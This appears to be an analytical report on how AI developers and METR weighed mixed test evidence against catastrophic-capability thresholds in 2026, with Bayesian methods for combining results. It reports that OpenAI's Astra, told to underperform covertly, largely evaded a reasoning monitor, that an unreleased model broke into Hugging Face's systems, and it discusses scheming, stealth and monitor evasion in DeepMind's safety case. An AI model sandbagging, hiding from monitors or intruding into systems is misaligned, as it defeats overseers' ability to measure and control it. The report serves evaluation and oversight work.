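Astra was below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level in biology, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI had recently replaced two of its three earlier tests, but Astra was below the old thresholds too. OpenAI expects to revise the new thresholds, three of which it based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

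A more serious reason for caution about this rule-out is that OpenAI concluded it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. OpenAI had instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions on which it had done this, compared with nearly all of them for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reached its conclusion even though it found no covert underperformance when it only told Astra that the reasoning was monitored.

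### How OpenAI reached its first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Before reaching a firmer finding, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. By 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

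OpenAI used two standards of evidence. It started strengthening security when it could not rule out the capability, but gave the formal rating only after it had positive evidence. The 2025 framework had already committed the company to start work on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold.

Some of the evidence for the rating was weaker than it looked. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But some of those flaws may have been in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

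The strongest evidence came from tests on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the defences in the official public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

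Results were more mixed in an outside test by the security company Irregular, which set Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

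Whether these results meet the definition of Critical depends on two of its words, "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's experts showed success against one browser and one operating system, and the company doesn't explain how many systems would count as many. The text of the OpenAI system card also doesn't give a score on any cyber test that would have been enough. Still, the failures in Irregular's tests don't cancel the successes, and a strict reading of "many" would have delayed the rating until the model had broken into more critical systems. OpenAI's judgement looks sound, but another company could have used the same definition and results to rate the model only High.

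It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. The 2025 framework required it to halt further development if a model was Critical, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did pause some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, but it attributes that pause to a separate incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back its largest training run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This could count as keeping the promise if the duty to halt began only with the formal rating, because OpenAI had described its safeguards by then. The continued work is hard to reconcile with the promise if the duty began earlier, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the capability.

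OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The system card published two weeks later still used the 2025 definition. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's protections by stage, from sandboxes during research to safeguards against misuse after release.

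### A threshold has to exist before it can fire

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted the same simulated network attack. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Yet only GPT-5.5 met a formal cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy didn't have one. METR had listed cyber operations among the threats covered by Anthropic's 2025 policy, but none of the four thresholds in the current version is about hacking.

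With only ten runs, two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about one time in six, so the result is only moderate evidence that Mythos Preview was better at the attack. It does not support the conclusion, suggested by comparing the two companies' formal ratings, that GPT-5.5 was the more dangerous model.

Anthropic had no if-then commitment for hacking, but it was still free to restrict Mythos Preview. It states that its policy doesn't cover every risk it considers important, and that it may take precautions its commitments don't require. Without a threshold, conflicting evidence is also harder to notice, because nobody has to explain why a worrying result did not lead to action.

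The table compares what each text provides for. The companies have sometimes been more cautious in practice.

| Framework | Rule for combining results | Who decides | Default when evidence is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Written argument, with no tests fixed in advance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None stated for weapons; for sabotage, a plausible risk is enough |
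| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Preset scores and holistic judgement | Chief executive or a designate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | None stated; OpenAI has often treated the model as over the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Early-warning alert, then judgement about the critical level | The company | An alert can stand without a finding that the model has reached the critical level |
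| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.1 | Measurable risk tiers, with no rule for combining results | The developer | Left to the developer |
| California SB 53 | The developer's own published method | The developer | Left to the developer |

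## What happened when the evidence on automated AI research was mixed in 2026?

For much of 2026, the evidence was mixed on one of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for automated research. It covers AI that could do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic currently assesses only AI research, where it thinks models are probably strongest and their ability is easier to judge. Faster AI progress could also quickly lead to all the other dangers Anthropic's policy covers.

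### Two ways to meet the threshold

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold through replacement or acceleration. Replacement means its models could stand in for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Acceleration means AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing more of the research.

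Acceleration requires two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than, say, more staff or computing power, so that progress would probably speed up even more if the trend continued.

The new rate has to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which together is worth nine times as much computing. A doubled rate would be worth 81 times as much. If computing power still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would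 normally take three years. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

Either route is enough to meet the threshold, so even if evidence shows that AI can't do a researcher's job, it could still speed up researchers' work enough to qualify. The words "observe or expect" make the threshold easier still to meet, since a forecast can satisfy it. But the policy doesn't specify how confident the forecast must be or how soon the doubling must come. Under a literal reading, a company that expected AI to double the pace of progress five years from now would already satisfy that condition.

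### February: a survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. It focused on whether the model could fully automate research, and it used a version of the threshold that had been updated by the time of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026).

Models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

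Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted them again. Anthropic reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

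The bigger problem was that the lowest option was broad enough to include a 40 percent chance. If all 15 of the others had put the chance that the model met the threshold at 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did. Yet a 40 percent chance would be alarming in an argument that the risk is very low.

Following up only the worrying answers could also bias the result, because Anthropic would not have found out if some of the other 11 employees had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also noticed that staff were told at the start of the survey that their answers would help rule the next safety level in or out, and that the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted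 that staff could judge such things well, since developers in its own trial had misjudged how much AI helped them.

METR also found a gap in the February argument itself. Even if AI can't fully automate research, it might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction, which could still speed up progress enormously. The acceleration route in the current policy covers this possibility.

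METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Although the conclusion was right, Anthropic's report gave readers little reason to believe it, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in that report.

METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient. By August, the disagreement centred on a measure of this kind.

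### August: a speed-up just short of two

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities without writing more hard tasks. But Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research problem it chose poorly which measures of success and information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks.

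This was decent evidence against replacement, but weak evidence for or against acceleration. METR found the model's abilities roughly in line with the existing trend, but one model can't show whether that trend has recently steepened.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. The risk report also covered an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, but it was not slowing development overall.

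The public version of the report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

From the private report, METR calculated that overall progress was running at 1.97 times its old rate. If that figure were exact, a year's work would fall short of a doubling by about 11 days of ordinary progress, a gap far too small for any available measurement to detect. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, especially as the company privately considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

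In its review, published on 5 November, METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold but agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. These judgments are consistent because METR treats the threshold as an early warning.

### November: an estimate with most of the evidence missing

METR published a second document the same day, after an unusually close look inside the company. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff reviewed unreleased models' benchmark scores, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

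METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. An outsider who saw all the evidence might therefore still have found the case unclear.

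According to Bot Mutiny, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Learning that the pace was 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. Brinsa adds that most, but not all, of the team held this view.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval therefore understates the uncertainty in the estimate.

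When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so including the rivals' models could distort the comparison. Which explanation is right matters because 1.9 is almost a doubling, while 1.4 is well short of one.

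The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy also requires a doubling of the fastest pace the company ever sustained without much AI help. Brinsa notes that progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The speedup would be less than 1.9 times if the same progress were compared with a faster earlier period.

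Evidence from unreleased models pointed the other way. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. Adding the newest one raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for a recent Haiku model.

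METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

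The evidence bears on the parts of the threshold in different ways:

| Part of the threshold | Signs that Anthropic had met it | Signs that it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Models could replace all research staff | Claude wrote most of the merged code; staff described some autonomous work in model training | Mythos 5 made poor research choices and probably couldn't automate projects of several weeks |
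| Progress has doubled | METR's overall estimate was about 2 | The index gave 1.9, or 1.4 with other developers' models; gains on open-ended work were unclear |
| Anthropic expects progress to double | METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year | Some equally good fits to the data showed almost no acceleration so far |
| Automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Training compute did not explain the change; METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI | Hiring and other factors had also contributed, especially in late 2025 |

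Replacement was still some way off. The condition about the cause was easy to satisfy, because it requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible. The decision therefore depended on whether Anthropic observed or expected a doubling. The public measurements could not establish whether one had already happened, but they gave the company good reason to expect one.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the line?

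Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's report and the wording of the policy that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra also worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Computing power contributes part of the progress and was not growing faster, so improvements in software would have to come perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3. Software improvements depend in turn on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra used, these two inputs matter equally, so with fixed computing power, output grows with the square root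 of labour:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Two to three times the software progress would therefore take four to nine times the labour. New ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so sustaining the faster pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough figure for the necessary speed-up was ten times. By the same formula, researchers who worked twice as fast would speed up software progress by only about 1.4 times. Anyone told that AI has made research "twice as fast" therefore needs to know whether this refers to the researchers or to the progress.

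In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's ten. This is weak evidence that a doubling occurred, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's calculation starts by assuming a doubling. The calculation does show that a doubling would require a much larger change in researchers' daily work than "a factor of two" suggests.

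Cotra's reading of the threshold is reasonable if "about twice" counts as double. On a strict reading, an index estimate of 1.9 is not enough, even before accounting for the policy's tougher baseline. The redacted evidence may have been stronger, but outsiders can't check.

Other commentators accepted the acceleration but disagreed about how surprising or well supported it was. Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising, because a system card from about six weeks earlier had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and thought it odd that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) called the central finding significant despite the redactions and the uncertainty about complex real-world work. Some news coverage omitted that uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown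 calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Brinsa was more troubled that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence".

As Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish is one of the two people who make the final decision. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive. METR noted that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

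Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing on 10 November, a day after the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 placed that model below it. The company based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic and Cotra agreed that the threshold had been met, but Cotra thought the doubling had already happened, while the company relied on the word "expect".

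That word gave Anthropic a lot of freedom over the timing. By the summer, Anthropic had already written in its private report that a more than twofold speed-up was plausible. It is unclear from the policy why that did not count as an expectation in August, while the evidence in November was enough. Almost four months passed between the July coverage date and the declaration, which at a doubled pace would amount to nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

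### What the declaration required

Anthropic's policy lists several plans for when the company meets this threshold, but does not require a general pause. The company intends to complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Finally, it plans to check Claude's behaviour systematically, and to attack its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses.

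These plans are less binding than they sound. According to the policy, the list summarizes commitments made elsewhere, including in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals "are not hard commitments". The policy also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, such as protecting models against theft by top-tier states and preventing even a company's own chief executive from misusing them. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

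Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has a model that crosses the threshold, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that case, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The declaration alone doesn't establish such a lead.

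The firmest new duty is outside review. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, at least one independent reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The Trust can also request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, so the later declaration probably reduced outside scrutiny only slightly in this case.

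Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, which leaves a loophole in that duty. A model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold, and the company had just concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not. Taken literally, the rule would therefore not require an outside review of a heavily redacted report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic would have trouble defending that reading, because its plans for this threshold also include outside review of its risk reports. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

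## How should mixed test results be combined into one decision?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a formula for turning conflicting results into a decision. Medicine has long had one, which requires estimates of how often each test gives false positives and false negatives, how likely the danger seemed before testing, and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. AI developers know few of these numbers, but a worked example shows which of them matter most and when a rough guess is good enough.

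### What a single result is worth

A test's sensitivity is the chance that it is positive when the dangerous capability is present. Its specificity is the chance that it is negative when the capability is absent. A test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity misses one dangerous model in five and gives a false alarm for one harmless model in ten.

The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable that result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025), a paper on animal experiments, gives the standard formulas:

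likelihood ratio of a positive = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a negative = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

For the test above, a positive has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, and a negative has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. The evaluator converts the earlier probability (the prior) into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. A prior of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. A positive result raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47 percent, and a negative lowers the probability to 2.4 percent. Even after a positive from a fairly good test, the model is slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous, because it was nine times as likely to be harmless before the test.

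With several tests, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by each test's likelihood ratio. This works only if the tests are independent, meaning that among dangerous models, and likewise among models that aren't dangerous, an error on one test doesn't change the chance of an error on another.

### Any-of, two-of-three and all-of

Suppose a developer has three independent tests of the same capability, each as accurate as the one above. An any-of rule misses a dangerous model only if all three tests miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time. But it clears a harmless model only if all three tests are negative, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent of the time. The table also shows the expected results for 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous.

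| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models that set it off | Misses per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.8 | 243.9 |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 10.4 | 25.2 |
| All-of | 51.2% | 0.1% | 48.8 | 0.9 |

The all-of rule misses almost half of the dangerous models, even though each test on its own catches 80 percent of them. A developer that waits for every test to agree therefore demands much stronger evidence than it may realise. Choosing between the other two rules is harder, because any-of produces about ten fewer misses but about 219 more false alarms.

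### The costs set the threshold

Signal detection theory, which studies decisions based on noisy evidence, provides a way to make that choice. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. If the developer acts, it expects to lose (1 − p) × F, because the measures are wasted only if the model is harmless. If it doesn't act, it expects to lose p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

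p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 percent, even if it thinks the model is probably harmless.

The probability falls from a prior of 10 percent to 0.1 percent after three negatives and to 4.2 percent after one positive and two negatives. It rises to 61 percent after two positives and one negative, and to 98 percent after three positives. The developer should therefore follow the two-of-three rule and act on two positives but not on one. The choice is close because any-of becomes the better rule once a miss is about 23 times as harmful as a false alarm. Over the 1,000 models, two-of-three does as much harm as 233 false alarms, any-of as much as 260, and all-of as much as 977. All-of is worse than skipping the tests and applying the measures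 to every model, which would cause 900 false alarms.

M is the expected loss from lacking the promised measures when the capability is present. Using the full cost of a catastrophe would overstate it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and there is a 10 percent chance that an undetected capability leads to one that the measures would have prevented. M is then $10 billion. If a false alarm costs $500 million in delays and unnecessary safeguards, M is twenty times F. If the promised measure is a long pause that costs $5 billion, M is only twice F and the threshold rises to 33 percent. The same evidence can therefore justify a cheap measure but not an expensive one, which is the basis for partial measures. F should also include any loss of trust in later warnings.

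### The same votes can mean opposite things

In the example, one positive and two negative results give a 4.2 percent probability of danger, just below the threshold. If the two negative tests had only 30 percent sensitivity, perhaps because the testers gave the model few attempts and no tools, a dangerous model would test negative 70 percent of the time and a harmless one 90 percent of the time. Each negative result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.78 and be barely reassuring. The probability of danger would be 35 percent, and the developer should act.

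Saturated tests have the reverse problem. Suppose a test is so easy that 99 percent of dangerous models and 80 percent of harmless ones exceed its cutoff. A positive on this test has a likelihood ratio of only 1.24. Two such positives and one negative from a good test leave the probability at 3.6 percent, below the threshold, even though most of the tests are positive.

| Results, from a prior of 10 percent | Positive tests | Probability of danger | Act if M is 20 times F? |
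|---|---|---|---|
| One positive and two negatives, all from good tests | 1 of 3 | 4.2% | No |
| One positive from a good test, two negatives from insensitive tests | 1 of 3 | 35% | Yes |
| Two positives from saturated tests, one negative from a good test | 2 of 3 | 3.6% | No |

A vote count hides these differences because it gives every result the same weight. It also ignores how far a score is from its threshold. Astra's virology score was well above its threshold, which is probably stronger evidence than a score just above it, but either would count as one positive. Engineers who combine sensors face the same problem. *An Evidence Hierarchy for Bayesian Object Classification via OSINT-Aided Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion* (2026), which is about identifying threatening objects, uses a majority vote only as a simple baseline. Its own method combines the likelihoods from all the sensors before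 classifying the object.

The laboratory trial of novices is a real example of a weak negative, because it would have missed a doubling of the odds of success 64 percent of the time. If the trial would have found no significant effect 95 percent of the time with a useless model, the likelihood ratio of its result is 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.67. That result would lower the probability that the model doubles the odds from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

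Careful weighing matters more when the threshold is low. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of rules for combining probabilities, found that several rules give different numbers but lead to the same yes-or-no decision when the threshold is 50 percent. In the example, 4.2 percent and 35 percent are both below 50 percent, so someone asking only whether the model is more likely dangerous than not would treat them alike. At a threshold of 4.8 percent, only the 35 percent estimate would trigger the safety measures.

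A result can also weaken another result without being evidence of safety. For instance, ExploitBench's flaws may have leaked into Astra's training data. That possibility made Astra's perfect score weaker evidence of hacking skill, but it did not suggest that Astra was bad at hacking. The right correction is to move the positive result's likelihood ratio closer to 1, not to add a negative result to the count.

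### Tests that share a blind spot

All these figures assume that the tests are independent. Tests of the same AI model often aren't, because one team may run them with the same tools and prompts, and a model that deliberately underperforms may do so on all of them.

Suppose one dangerous model in ten hides its ability from all three tests. Each test can still have 80 percent sensitivity if it catches 89 percent of the others. But the any-of rule now catches 89.9 percent of dangerous models instead of 99.2 percent, so it misses more than twelve times as many. More tests of the same kind can't bring the miss rate below 10 percent. If the prior probability of danger is 10 percent, three negative results now reduce it to only 1.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

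*A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) measures this effect for two ultrasound markers. A rule that acts if either marker is positive had an estimated sensitivity of 58 percent when the markers were treated as independent, but 41 percent when the link between them was included. Wrongly assuming independence makes an any-of rule's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. Under an all-of rule, the errors are reversed. A developer that uses an any-of rule because it seems to catch nearly everything is therefore especially vulnerable if its tests miss the same dangers.

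Evaluators will rarely know the exact correlation between tests, but they can record which assumptions the tests share. *Every pooling rule has its world* makes a similar point about proofs that rely on some of the same uncertain premises. Someone who tracks the premises can calculate the chance that at least one proof holds, but with three or more proofs, a single probability for each is generally not enough. For AI tests, the shared premises might be that the model was trying its best, that the prompts were good enough, or that the questions had not leaked into its training data. If five negative results all assume the model tried its best, doubt about that assumption weakens all five.

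### Invented priors and disputed costs

Nobody has a record of dangerous and harmless models from which to calculate a prior, so the 10 percent in the example is invented. With one positive and two negatives from good tests, the developer should act only if its prior is above 11.2 percent. Someone who wanted a different decision could get it by raising the prior from 10 to 12 percent.

A rough prior is enough for the developer to choose a rule. With these tests and costs, two-of-three is the best rule for any prior from about 0.4 to 11 percent, and any-of is best from there up to 82 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 8 percent can therefore agree on two-of-three. If they agree before seeing any results, it is harder for either of them to pick a prior to get the decision they want.

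How bad each error would be is at least as contentious, partly because different people are affected. The developer bears most of the burden of a false alarm, while a miss mainly harms the public. Calculating how much worse a miss would have to be to justify acting can narrow the disagreement. At a probability of 35 percent, acting is right if a miss is more than 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm, which nearly everyone would accept for a weapons capability and a modest safeguard. At 4.2 percent, a miss would have to be 23 times as bad, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is.

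Sensitivity and specificity are also guesses. Doctors can check a test against patients whose disease they later confirm, but AI evaluators have no comparable group of models known to be dangerous, so they can't measure how many their tests would catch. The power calculation for the laboratory trial is a partial substitute, because it estimates how often the trial would detect an effect of a given size. Developers could publish such an estimate, with a range, for every test they rely on. The uncertainty doesn't affect a decision that would be the same across the whole range.

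### Adding tests until one gives the desired answer

A rule that triggers when at least k of n tests are positive is meaningful only if n is fixed in advance. If each test has 90 percent specificity, a harmless model has a 65 percent chance of at least one positive in ten independent tests. As the number of tests grows, a rule that triggers on any single positive will eventually trigger for almost every model.

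The opposite abuse is to repeat a test after a positive and report only the latest result. If a test detects a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, five attempts have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one negative. Anthropic's February survey had a milder form of this problem, because Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers.

Extra tests are useful if the developer reports and weighs all of them. One positive and nine negatives from independent tests as good as those in the example would be overwhelming evidence that the capability is absent. The likelihood calculation includes the nine negatives, which would have no effect under the any-of rule.

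### One capability, a chain or several routes

The tests discussed so far all concern one capability. When a harm requires several, results that seem to conflict may be consistent. Suppose loss of control requires three capabilities, and the evidence makes two of them 90 percent likely and the third 5 percent likely. If the capabilities are independent, the chance that the system has all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4 percent. If they tend to appear together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed the 5 percent for the least likely capability.

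When any one ability is enough, as with OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the same figures give a much higher probability. If three abilities were separate routes to harm, with probabilities of 90, 90 and 5 percent, the chance that at least one was present would be at least 90 percent, and 99 percent if they were independent. Averaging the three gives 62 percent, which is badly wrong in both cases.

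When a threat requires a chain of abilities, a model must have all of them to pose that threat, but a developer should not wait for every test to be positive. If a model has all three abilities and the developer tests each one once, using independent tests with 80 percent sensitivity, all three tests will be positive only 51 percent of the time. The developer should first weigh the evidence on each ability to estimate how likely the model is to have it, and then combine those probabilities.

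People can disagree about which capabilities a harm requires. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The company reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and argued from test results that Gemini lacked at least one of them. If severe harm does require both, showing that the model lacks one is enough to rule it out.

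Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, questioned whether it does. They pointed to a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and to a coding error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Neither required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. Because these were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model could do without stealth, but they undermine DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. The reviewers also argued that someone might supply the missing ability, for instance by including sensitive information in a prompt or granting an AI agent too much access. They recommended that DeepMind show that the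 model lacks both abilities.

### When a failed test is only weak evidence

In the same review, Barrett and colleagues examined how much Gemini's failures on the tests proved. For each claim, they considered whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak confirmation" for the claim that mattered, which was that Gemini lacked them in real use.

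One reason was that the tests overlapped. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. The reviewers estimated that the eleven amounted to about three truly distinct tests. If each failure halved the odds that the model had the ability, eleven independent failures would divide the odds by 2,048, while three would divide them by eight.

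The tests also measured other abilities, so a model that understood its situation might still fail to edit the file because it used its tools badly or gave up too soon. Of the five stealth tests, only the two on covering tracks and evading a monitor gave meaningful support for DeepMind's conclusion. Two others were weak evidence against it. In one, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection, though this may reflect persuasion more than stealth.

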